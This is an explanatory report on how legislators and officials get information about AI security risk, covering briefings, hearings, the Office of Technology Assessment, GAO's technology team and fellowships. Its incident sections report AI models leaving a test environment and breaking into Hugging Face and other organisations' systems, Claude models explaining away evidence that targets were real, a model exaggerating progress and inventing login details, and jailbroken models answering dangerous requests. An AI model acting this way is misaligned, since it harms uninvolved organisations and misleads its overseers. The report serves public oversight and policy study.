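# How legislators and officials learn about AI security risk

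## What AI security risk is and who informs policymakers about it

AI security risk is the danger that people misuse AI systems for attacks, that somebody steals or copies those systems, or that the systems act against their operators' intentions and do serious harm. Policymakers, including legislators and their staff, ministers and government officials, have to decide what to do about it, but hardly any of them can examine an AI model themselves. They depend on the experts they employ and on what others tell them in private briefings, public hearings, conferences and speeches. How well they decide depends partly on which of these sources they use.

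One AI security risk is misuse, such as a spy agency or criminal gang using an AI model to help it break into a company's network. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey reviewed by advisers from more than thirty countries and international organisations, reports that state-associated groups already use AI tools in their cyber operations, according to AI companies' own security analyses. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. Several companies put extra safeguards on models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out, but also did not establish, that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop such a weapon.

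Theft, in the narrow sense, means taking the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. A developer can also copy someone else's model without breaking in, through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

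Loss of control is an unusual security risk because it needs no attacker. A model does something harmful that its operators didn't ask for or want. In July 2026, models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant only to test the models.

The term "AI security risk" does not cover job losses, biased decisions or everyday chatbot errors. These problems matter for policy, but they require other experts and usually go to other committees.

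### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face breach did more than any report to make AI security risk a pressing subject. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent (a model running as a program that takes actions without a person directing each step) had broken into part of its production systems. The agent had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Staff found no tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. The company had reported the breach to the police and did not know whose model it was.

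Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) explained that several models had left a closed test environment during an internal test of their hacking skills and had entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers. One was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. In a later update, OpenAI added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services.

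A legislator briefed on the breach on 17 July would probably have concluded that it was a case of misuse, because Hugging Face guessed that the attacker had either tricked a commercial model or used a freely downloadable one. By 21 July the same event was known to be a case of lost control, which calls for quite different laws. Hugging Face had reported what it knew, but the fact that settled the matter was in OpenAI's records.

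Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then reviewed about 141,000 runs of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, with the earliest cases in April. In the most serious case, the models reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic found the incidents only through this review, and the two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed them.

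In September Anthropic withdrew part of that first account and disclosed another break-in, from January, which its July search had missed. In July the company had attributed the incidents mainly to a faulty test set-up, in which the models believed that the real internet was a simulation. After further study it concluded that the models had been too ready to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and reckless in pursuing the task. A policymaker who relied on the July version had a sincere account from the best-placed source, but it was wrong about whether the fault lay with the test set-up or with the model, which is the point that matters most for regulation.

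### Who has to understand the risk

"Policymaker" covers people with very different jobs, and a briefing that suits one of them can be useless to another.

A legislator may have ten minutes between votes to learn what she needs to know: whether the danger is real, how sure the experts are, and what decision she will face. Most members also sit on no committee that deals with AI, which the founders of a House caucus on AI safety cited as one of their concerns when they launched it in November (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). These members still vote on AI bills. Legislators in 48 US states had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026 by about the middle of the year, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

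Her personal aide has more time but covers many more subjects, including health care, farming and roads as well as AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that staff come to him with "my boss wants to do something on AI" and no further direction. Before getting into detail, an aide in that position needs to know which problems exist, which bills address them, whom to call, and what each of those people stands to gain.

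Specialists on a committee's staff, who draft the text of laws, need detailed knowledge because a law's scope can depend on a single word. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines whether American and European rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, cover models that a company uses only in-house. California's and New York's laws address internal use but do not define the key trigger word, "extensively". A federal bill from 2025 would allow enforcement only once a company releases a system to outsiders. Such a rule would not have applied to the OpenAI prototype that took part in the Hugging Face breach. A drafter who does not know that companies run their strongest models internally, sometimes with no plan to release them, has no reason to see a problem in the wording.

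An official who runs a government's computer systems instead needs to know what to watch for and what to do during an attack. For example, when Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the work because the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model, which anybody can download, and ran it on their own machines. The company advises other defenders to have such a model ready beforehand. That advice could save an agency days, though legislators have little need for it.

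A minister must also choose when to act. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while the harm may happen before conclusive data arrives. To make that choice, she needs to know how uncertain the evidence is and what harm could come from waiting, more than she needs further technical detail. In a parliamentary system, she can rely on a civil service to develop policy. Congress has to write the laws itself, as Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute points out in the Transformer article, and neither its members nor their staff are usually up to date with the latest technology.

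### Who knows what

All of these people face an information asymmetry, since developers usually know much more about their models than outsiders do. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers often don't disclose the data they trained a model on, the safety problems that came up during development, or the results of internal tests. The leading companies also use models in-house that are more capable than any the public can try, so outsiders judge the technology by older and weaker versions. Some of the secrecy is justified, because publishing everything would reveal trade secrets to rivals and could make models easier to attack.

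Once a product is on the market, its users, independent researchers, journalists and competitors produce evidence about it. Kwon and Casper argue that a model in internal use produces no such evidence. They compare this with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work at the plant with access to live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must file trial plans and results before a drug reaches the market. AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to reveal about internal use. California requires them to report serious incidents within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, but Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for the state to check the reports independently. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a fuller list of disclosures under four headings (capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance)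 and notes that no standard procedure for such reporting exists.

The 2026 incidents support Kwon and Casper's argument, but they also show that a developer may hold the records of an event without knowing that it took place. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's prototype because it broke into a company whose staff noticed. In Anthropic's cases, the organisations it had reached had not noticed anything, and Anthropic itself did not notice for months. A reporting deadline does little about an incident that the developer has missed.

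On 10 August, twenty-two members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Anthropic's chief executive to ask for information they could not get by other means (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They asked for the logs and a timeline of each incident, how often in the past year an internal model had gone beyond its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. Finally, they asked what the company still did not know, which may be the most useful question to put to any developer.

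Intelligence agencies hold another kind of information, chiefly about foreign governments. In the distillation case, the developers could see the traffic themselves. Anthropic announced on 23 February 2026 that three Chinese companies had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, figures that eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* repeats. In September the American agencies added three more companies and the judgement that the Chinese government was probably aware, which an outsider has almost no means of checking. China rejected the allegations on 9 September. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, quotes a memorandum on foreign distillation campaigns that the White House's science office issued on 23 April. The agencies' joint public warning came more than four months after that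 memorandum and more than six months after Anthropic's announcement, which had already given the outline.

Much of the information about AI security risk is public, including the laws and the companies' statements about the July incidents. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the most serious risks, and developers commonly publish test results when they release a new model. Those results deserve some suspicion because models have become better at distinguishing a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed.

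### The channels

Facts reach policymakers by several routes. A closed briefing is a private meeting where outsiders inform policymakers. It involves no state secrets and leaves no public record. A classified briefing is open only to people with clearance to hear state secrets, and they may not repeat what they learn. A hearing is a committee session, usually public, where invited witnesses testify and answer questions. The speeds in the table show roughly how long it takes a policymaker to hear about an event after it happens.

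| Channel | Who speaks | Who listens | Record | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house experts | Research-service analysts, committee specialists, government scientists | Members, aides, ministers | Major studies often public, advice to one office private | Hours for a question, months for a study |
| Closed briefing by a company | Executives, researchers, lobbyists | Members, aides, officials | No public record of what was said | Days |
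| Classified briefing | Intelligence and security agencies | Cleared members, staff and ministers | Secret | Days to weeks |
| Closed briefing by independents | Academics, think tanks, campaigners | Members, aides, officials | Usually none, unless the speakers publish | Days to weeks |
| Hearing and written evidence | Invited witnesses, and others who submit papers | The committee and the public | Transcript, video, published papers | Weeks to months |
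| Conference, summit or study visit | Companies, researchers, officials | Whoever gets an invitation or a ticket | Programme, sometimes recordings | Whenever the calendar allows |
| Official speech | Ministers, agency heads, senior legislators | Everyone | Text or video | Days to months |

The fastest ways to inform policymakers tend to leave the least for anyone to check. An email reaches a congressional office in seconds, and nobody questions the sender. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) cites a report that OpenAI emailed a number of congressional offices on 9 September to urge them to pass safety legislation. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the Senate hearing on the Hugging Face breach took place on 30 September, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its involvement,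 and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear.

Companies also have the money and staff to maintain these contacts. According to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, and Meta alone spent $26 million. Legislatures with little expertise of their own rely on company briefings. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to serve itself rather than the public. The briefings can still be accurate, and the companies were the only possible source for much of what Congress wanted to know about the July incidents.

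### Being told, understanding, being persuaded and acting

Accounts of how policymakers learn often do not distinguish between being told, understanding, being persuaded and acting. Being told is the easiest to establish, since a date and a list of attendees are nearly enough evidence.

One question in the House members' August letter showed that whoever drafted it understood why a model's written reasoning can be weak evidence. The members had noticed that Anthropic's "operational failure" explanation seemed to rest on what the models had written about their own reasoning. They pointed to Anthropic's earlier research, which had found that such written reasoning often leaves out what really drives a model's behaviour, and asked whether the company had tested its explanation in any other way. In September Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis alone,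 though it is unclear whether the letter played any part in this.

Legislators who understand the same facts can still disagree. Liu reported that senators at the September hearing split over whether slowing AI development would hand China the lead. More detail about Hugging Face could not have settled this, because they disagreed about what China would do and how much it would matter. Legislators can also be persuaded by things other than briefings. According to the account LaCasse relays, people close to the negotiations over a bipartisan Senate safety bill said its main impetus was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. The senators presumably learned little from him about any particular model, but they did learn that an insider was alarmed enough to quit.

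Informing legislators does not always lead to action. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. Its members were informed and evidently agreed on what to do, but Congress has done little to follow up, as the Associated Press noted in ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Legislators can also act before they have the information. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI on 10 September to get facts he did not yet have, and sent the company 16 questions.

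## Building expertise inside legislatures and ministries

The House members who wrote to Anthropic in August 2026 needed staff who knew what to ask, as did Senator Hawley when he sent OpenAI 16 questions. A legislature can hire such staff permanently, borrow them from outside for a year or so, or send its existing aides on a short course.

Permanent experts cost the public the most, and Congress cannot pay them anything near what OpenAI or Nvidia does. But they stay, and they remember what happened the last time a similar bill came up. A borrowed expert often costs the office nothing, because a foundation, scientific society or company pays her. She brings recent technical knowledge but tends to leave about when she has learned how Congress works. A course takes a few days and can give an aide the vocabulary and a list of people to call, but it hardly prepares the aide to check a developer's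 test results. Congress has tried all three, and in 1995 it closed the most ambitious of its permanent bodies, the Office of Technology Assessment.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, largely because legislators were getting technical advice from people with a stake in their decisions. Senator Edward Bartlett had complained in 1963 that committees too often relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved a programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Most other government experts worked for the president. Legislators who want to understand a frontier model today depend on its developer in much the same way.

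A board of twelve legislators, three from each party in each chamber, steered the office, and the office's director sat with them without a vote. A committee chair could request a study, alone or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board or the director could also start one, but an ordinary member could not. The staff then brought in outside specialists, many on contract, and put the draft through peer review. The finished assessment described Congress's options and the likely effects of each, but recommended none of them. This made the office an honest broker, meaning an adviser who presents evidence to show the full range of choices.

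In 23 years the office produced about 750 publications, including background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. By 1995 it had a budget of $22 million and around 200 staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Transformer puts that budget at $45 million in today's money.

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections after promising to shrink the government in their Contract With America. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an article from the time, records Senate Republicans' argument that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the Office of Technology Assessment's duties. Ron Packard, the Republican in charge of the House spending bill, conceded that the office had "done a good job" but said that other agencies could do the same work. A compromise would have moved the office into the research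 service with $15 million and 50 fewer jobs. The Senate's spending committee objected that a merger would damage the research service, and the compromise never became law.

The official reason for closing the office was therefore that it duplicated work done elsewhere. Many Republicans also thought it was biased, a complaint that dated back at least to its work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused part of the office of trying to discredit the shield, though it praised the office's quality controls in the same paper. Rush Holt, a physicist who later sat in Congress as a Democrat, replied in 2016 that the technology plainly would not work as its backers claimed and that the office had said so. The office's evenly split board did not protect it from the charge of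 bias, and probably could not have, because a finding that damages one party's main programme looks partisan to that party whether or not it is right. A finding that an AI model is too dangerous to release would meet the same reaction.

Both supporters and opponents complained that the office was slow. A full study could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, said that reports often arrived well after Congress had decided. This objection is serious for AI, where the accepted explanation of the Hugging Face breach changed within five days and Anthropic's account of its own incidents changed within two months. An 18-month study would suit a question whose answer changes more slowly, such as how government inspectors could check what a company does with models it never releases. The office's defenders say that it also gave briefings, testimony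 and informal advice, which took much less time.

Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so reviving it would mainly take money and a new board. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending act omitted the money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that an equivalent body would now cost closer to $100 million a year. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* lists the old office's "political baggage" among conservatives' remaining doubts.

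### The Government Accountability Office's technology team

Much of the work has passed to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team with 49 staff. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports 166 staff at the end of September 2024 and a plan for 175 a year later, though accounts of the team often give its size as "more than 100". The team is nearly as large as the OTA was.

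Only some of these people work on AI. Their fields range from microbiology to nuclear physics, and since 2019 the team has produced 67 audits of federal science programmes and 32 technology assessments. Its Innovation Lab, which builds and tests AI tools, has 15 staff, including eight data scientists.

The team's informal advice is probably more useful than its reports to somebody drafting an AI law. In 2023 and 2024, GAO experts commented on 17 draft bills for eight committees and the staff of five members. They helped one committee for six months before it met to amend and vote on several AI bills, and they sometimes answered within 24 hours. They also brief committee staff before hearings, write questions for witnesses and suggest whom to invite. Congressional staff had asked for this kind of help. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported that staff interviewed for a 2019 study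 wanted a "standing roster of experts" in place of each office's own contact list. GAO's figures show that offices use the service, but not whether the advice improved any bills.

The team answers the complaint about speed better than the OTA did, but it lacks some of the OTA's distinctive features, such as a steering board of legislators from both parties. Graves and Lips (2021) warned in *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO’s Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program* that the team's hardest task would be getting unconventional work cleared inside an organisation of more than 3,000 people built around auditing. They proposed a separate budget line and more freedom over research. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but does not fully replace the OTA.

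Its choice of subjects leaves another gap. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 finished or ongoing technology assessments since 2019. Eight have AI in the title. Most of those concern medicine, natural disasters or generative AI in general, and one concerns AI for cybersecurity. None has model theft or loss of control as its stated subject, so a legislator who wanted a long, neutral study of what happened in July would have to request a new one.

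Funding is also getting tighter. Orice Williams Brown, GAO's acting head, told senators in April 2026 that the agency's budget had been flat since 2024. Even the 5.9 per cent increase she requested would leave its workforce about a tenth smaller than at the end of fiscal year 2024. The year before, House members tried and failed to cut GAO's funding nearly in half, according to ArcaMax. Staff numbers began falling much earlier elsewhere in Congress. Graves and Lips count more than 1,000 committee posts and 2,500 support-agency posts lost since 1989.

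### Borrowed experts

Fellowships supply some of the missing expertise. A fellow is usually a scientist or engineer who works in a legislator's office or on a committee's staff for a limited time with outside funding. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs one of the best-known programmes. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in new technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Private donors fund both TechCongress and Horizon.

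Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, joined the AAAS programme in 2023 as one of six fellows recruited quickly to work on AI. She was hired faster than most permanent government staff. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) recalls that she interviewed on 15 August, received an offer three days later, and was flying to Washington by the end of the month.

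She worked for Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. She analysed AI bills, met companies, federal agencies and constituents, and trained the office's staff to use AI. She also handled bills on space and aviation. Then she listed ideas for new AI laws, and Kelly chose which ones to pursue.

Wagstaff (2025), in *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress*, describes drafting a bill for a national campaign to teach consumers what AI can and cannot do. She had written research papers and funding proposals but never a bill, so she relied on a guidebook. She also needed a Republican partner, ideally one on the Commerce Committee. One office declined because Senator Kelly did not sit on that committee, another was busy with a different AI topic, and a third asked whether the bill could cost nothing. Senator Mike Rounds eventually agreed, and he and Kelly introduced the bill in July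 2024. It did not pass. In May 2025 four senators reintroduced it, merged with a similar bill but without the national strategy or any funding. As of July, the Commerce Committee had yet to act on it.

Wagstaff's doctorate helped her see what consumers misunderstand about AI, but the bill's progress depended on committee seats, timing and cost, none of which was a technical matter. A long-serving aide would have known about these obstacles from the start, which is a good reason to pair a borrowed expert with permanent staff. One colleague whom Wagstaff thanks in her account still works for Kelly and now supports his work on AI, space, banking, homeland security, immigration and several other subjects.

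Demand for fellows exceeds supply. Wagstaff counted 36 AAAS fellows in Congress for about 90 openings. Some fellows also stay in the field after their placements end. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a supporter's profile of the institute, claims that every fellow who had finished the Horizon programme remained in policy or public service.

### The dispute over who pays for fellows

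In October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Bordelon described Open Philanthropy as tied to leading AI companies. Critics told him that the network was drawing Congress towards AI's long-term dangers and away from rules that would bind those companies sooner.

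*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Open Philanthropy paid for a fellow in the office of each of the three senators leading the work on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was preparing a licensing plan for AI, had one of these fellows, who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. This was legal because a 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people working in Congress and federal agencies.

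Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it "a conflict of interest". He argued that fellows should not draft laws or brief legislators on subjects in which their funders have an interest. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Jason Matheny, who headed the RAND Corporation while it helped shape the Biden administration's AI policy, had once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

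Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. He also said its fellows hold varied views on those risks, as TYT (2023), an online news programme, reported.

Zwetsloot's reply addresses the suspicion that Horizon picks fellows to push one view of AI, and Lazzaro's account of the Politico report gives no example of a fellow changing a bill on a funder's behalf. But a funder can also shape advice by deciding which kind of expert becomes plentiful, and the reply does less to answer this milder charge. When Open Philanthropy advertised its own technology policy fellowship, it sought people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, and said that managing those effects was one of its top priorities. A donor worried about job losses or biased decisions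 would have advertised for different people.

The placements do little to show whether donors wanted influence. A donor who did would put fellows in the offices that write AI law, but those offices also have the most use for an AI expert. The incidents of 2026 made it harder to argue that loss of control was a distraction from real problems. Stretton's objection still stands because it concerns who pays, and it would apply equally to fellows who turned out to be right.

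But his rule would leave few fellows to work on AI policy unless Congress paid for them, because a foundation that pays for AI fellows nearly always cares about AI policy, and its fellows would be barred from the subject. Kosar thinks that privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, but he asks why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Until Congress hires its own experts, an office can at least publish who pays each fellow and have a permanent staff member check any text the fellow drafts.

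### Short courses

The Foundation for American Innovation trains people who already have government jobs. Its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship takes mid-career staff from Congress and the administration. It also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, which offers dinners, sessions with experts and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Samuel Hammond, who directs the foundation's AI policy work, told Transformer that technical talent is scarce across Congress, "but especially on the right".

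Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) holds a three-day boot camp for congressional staff each summer. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the programme for the 10 to 12 August session, lists 24 participants from both parties and both chambers. One was the lead AI aide to Representative Jay Obernolte, who had released a draft federal AI law of nearly 270 pages with a Democratic colleague in June. Others worked mainly on health, energy or appropriations. Ethics rules require congressional staff to disclose publicly who paid for privately sponsored travel.

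Participants heard mostly from Stanford academics, in sessions of about an hour on data, chips, health care, robots, schools, energy and law. AI security risk took up a small part of the timetable, with an hour on safe AI, an hour on AI agents and 90 minutes on national security. The safe AI session drew its examples from driverless cars and autonomous aircraft, although OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach less than three weeks earlier. The program suits an aide who covers every subject, but one who has to write a rule on internal testing would need far more training.

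Industry speakers had some of the best slots. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, spoke at the second evening's dinner, and John Hennessy, a former Stanford president who chairs Google's parent company, took part in the closing session. Both know the industry very well, and the programme states their positions openly. Hammond's warning about Nvidia still applies, because the company has many chip experts but earns its money from chip sales, and these aides work on rules for those sales, among other things.

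One boot camp participant was Senator Hawley's policy counsel for technology, who listed AI alignment and control (getting AI systems to do what people intend, and containing them when they do not) among his interests. Four weeks later, Hawley opened his investigation into OpenAI. The boot camp may have improved the investigation's questions, or the aide Hawley sent may already have known what to ask.

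Courses inside Congress reach many more people. More than 500 congressional staff registered for four AI seminars that GAO gave in 2022. An hour's seminar teaches less than three days at Stanford, but it doesn't require a trip to California or include a dinner talk by a company's chief executive.

### How other countries do it

The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag, similar to the office that the United States closed, has advised the parliament since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract. About six months after the launch of ChatGPT, it published a study of generative AI that was one of the first by any parliament, according to Transformer. This suggests that careful work doesn't have to take the 18 months that the US office took.

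Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, relies on briefings of a few pages, and members of both Houses sit on its board with outside scientists. It is small and has no laboratory for testing models. The country's strongest technical team is in the government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and has exemptions from civil service pay limits so that it can compete with developers for staff. Its parent department also brings in people from industry on year-long secondments.

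Higher pay addresses the obstacle Congress complains about most, but it builds ministers' knowledge before Parliament's. A member of Parliament who wants to challenge the government's AI policy may find that the best-informed public-sector experts work for the minister she is challenging. American legislators created the OTA to get out of this position. A country that wants both good policy and good scrutiny needs expertise in both government and parliament, though parliament can have much less of it.

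Canada has a lighter arrangement, in which about a dozen AI experts report regularly to policymakers. It costs little, but such a group cannot read draft bills overnight the way GAO's staff do.

The Politburo, the two dozen or so people who lead China's Communist Party, holds regular study sessions at which an invited scholar lectures and the party leader then speaks. The session on 25 April 2025 was about AI. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture and made policy suggestions. Xi Jinping called for technological self-reliance and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

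A session like this presents a subject to all the top decision-makers at once, which no American channel can do. But the leadership chooses the lecturer, and no second expert publicly disputes what he says. The official report gives Xi's remarks at length but almost nothing of Zheng's, so outsiders can read the leaders' conclusions but learn very little about what Zheng told them.

### Signs that in-house expertise is failing

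The easiest sign of expertise to spot is what an office does with a company's claim. In their letter, the House members challenged Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents. An office without a capable aide would probably have repeated that explanation or asked the company to expand on it. When an aide quotes a developer's figure, it helps to ask who would dispute it and on what grounds. If she can't name anyone, or would have to ask the company's lobbyist, the office is passing on information it can't assess.

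An office that depends on a single fellow for AI expertise has a similar weakness. It may discover only after the fellow leaves that none of the remaining staff can explain the office's own AI bill.

Bills can show the problem too. Long passages that match a proposal from a company, trade association or campaign group reveal where the text came from. Drafters often reuse good wording, and outsiders sometimes know best what a clause has to cover, so copying becomes a failure only when the sponsor's staff cannot explain why a definition or threshold is there, what it leaves out, and who gains from the omission. A convenient test is to ask an aide whether her bill would have covered the OpenAI prototype from the Hugging Face breach. If she understands the bill, she can answer and point to the words that decide it.

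## Taking briefings from AI companies and security agencies

An aide can check her bill against the OpenAI prototype only because OpenAI disclosed that it existed. When a question depends on an unreleased model or a company's logs, policymakers have to ask the developer, and they mostly ask in private. In one week of April 2026, OpenAI briefed several House and Senate committees as well as the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Anthropic told Axios that it regularly briefs congressional staff. Security agencies also brief legislators about foreign governments and sometimes about the models themselves.

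### How a briefing works

Either side can propose a briefing, and whoever proposes it usually picks the subject. On 21 July 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global public affairs, said that Sam Altman would come to Washington the following week to brief the administration and legislators on the company's next models and how they would affect work. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026) reported that officials were then finishing a framework for reviewing the safety of such models. Also on 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face breach.

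On 3 August, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez were still asking Altman for a briefing about the breach, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). Ogles is the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Ramirez is its senior Democrat. They wanted to know how the models had got round the safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner. Their request has no legal force, so the company can decide when to give the briefing and whom to send.

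Who is invited to a briefing determines who learns from it and who can object. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was due to meet only the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, according to *Anthropic CEO Meeting Senate Banking GOP on Tuesday* (Rabello, 2026). The committee handles export controls, which Amodei had campaigned to tighten.

Briefings for a whole chamber are rarer. In July 2023, about 70 of the 100 senators attended a classified briefing on AI by the deputy defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and other senior officials, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*. It was the second of three briefings for all senators. The first covered the current state of AI and the third covered its future, according to *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing The Third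 All-Senate Briefing*.

Members can discuss a closed but unclassified briefing unless they have promised not to, and many talk to reporters on the way out. Repeating secrets from a classified briefing can be a crime, so a member who learns something important in one cannot check it with an outside expert, use it in a public debate, or tell voters how it affected her vote. Senator Mark Warner confirmed that the head of the NSA had briefed him on Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills, but gave no details (Nickel and Miller, 2026, *New era of cyber threats*).

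### The House Homeland Security Committee's sessions

The House Homeland Security Committee (2025), which oversees America's civilian cyber defences, first sought Anthropic's help in public. In a letter of 26 November 2025, it asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify about a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to attack about 30 targets. Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Nearly all the letter's information about the campaign came from Anthropic's own report, including the admission that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its progress and invented login details.

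Logan Graham testified for Anthropic on 17 December. He works on its frontier red team, which tests what the company's models could do for an attacker. In the disclosure form he filed with the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), he listed no federal grants or contracts on the hearing's subject and described voluntary agreements under which the American and British governments test Anthropic's models before release. Five months later he briefed the same committee in private, where the disclosure rules for witnesses do not apply.

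By the spring of 2026 much of the committee's contact with AI companies was private. Axios noted that the committee's Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino, was hosting closed roundtables with technology executives. On 22 April the committee and a research centre of the Department of Homeland Security invited all House members to try jailbroken models, which answer dangerous requests because somebody has removed or bypassed their safeguards. The organisers used American and foreign models and concealed the models' names. According to Nickel (2026), in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI*, the centre's researchers also reported that an ordinary model had refused to help plan an attack while an altered one had complied.

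August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, told reporters afterwards that what he had seen was "very scary". The session showed that such models will answer, but a member typing in questions can't tell whether the answers would work, or whether they give an attacker more than he could find in a library. AI companies have tested this at much greater length for biological weapons without settling it.

Frightening demonstrations get members' attention but can also lead them to the wrong remedy. Pfluger also called for guardrails, but rules about the guardrails on commercial chatbots would do little about altered models, whose guardrails have already been removed. Dealing with altered models would probably mean restricting which models developers may release for download, a much more contentious proposal. Ogles came closer to the problem when he pointed out that most of what he had seen was easy to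 obtain.

The next day, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the committee's staff on their new hacking-capable models in separate classified sessions. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public, while OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers. A committee aide told Axios that the briefings also touched on the White House memorandum about Chinese distillation. Separate sessions let each company discuss its product without a competitor listening, but neither could dispute what the other said. Staff can partly make up for this by asking both companies the same questions.

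The members had their own briefing on 13 May, when Graham and Josh Tilstra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, gave them a live demonstration of Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Lou Correa, a California Democrat, told Nickel and Miller that the presenters had shown "how to break into my bank account" by exploiting weaknesses in code. Garbarino asked afterwards when China would catch up, and thought it might be only six to twelve months behind.

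Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, missed the session, as did Ogles and Ramirez, who would lead any subcommittee hearing on Mythos. Ramirez's office said that staff would give her a summary. There was no transcript to read, so a summary was probably the most an absent member could get.

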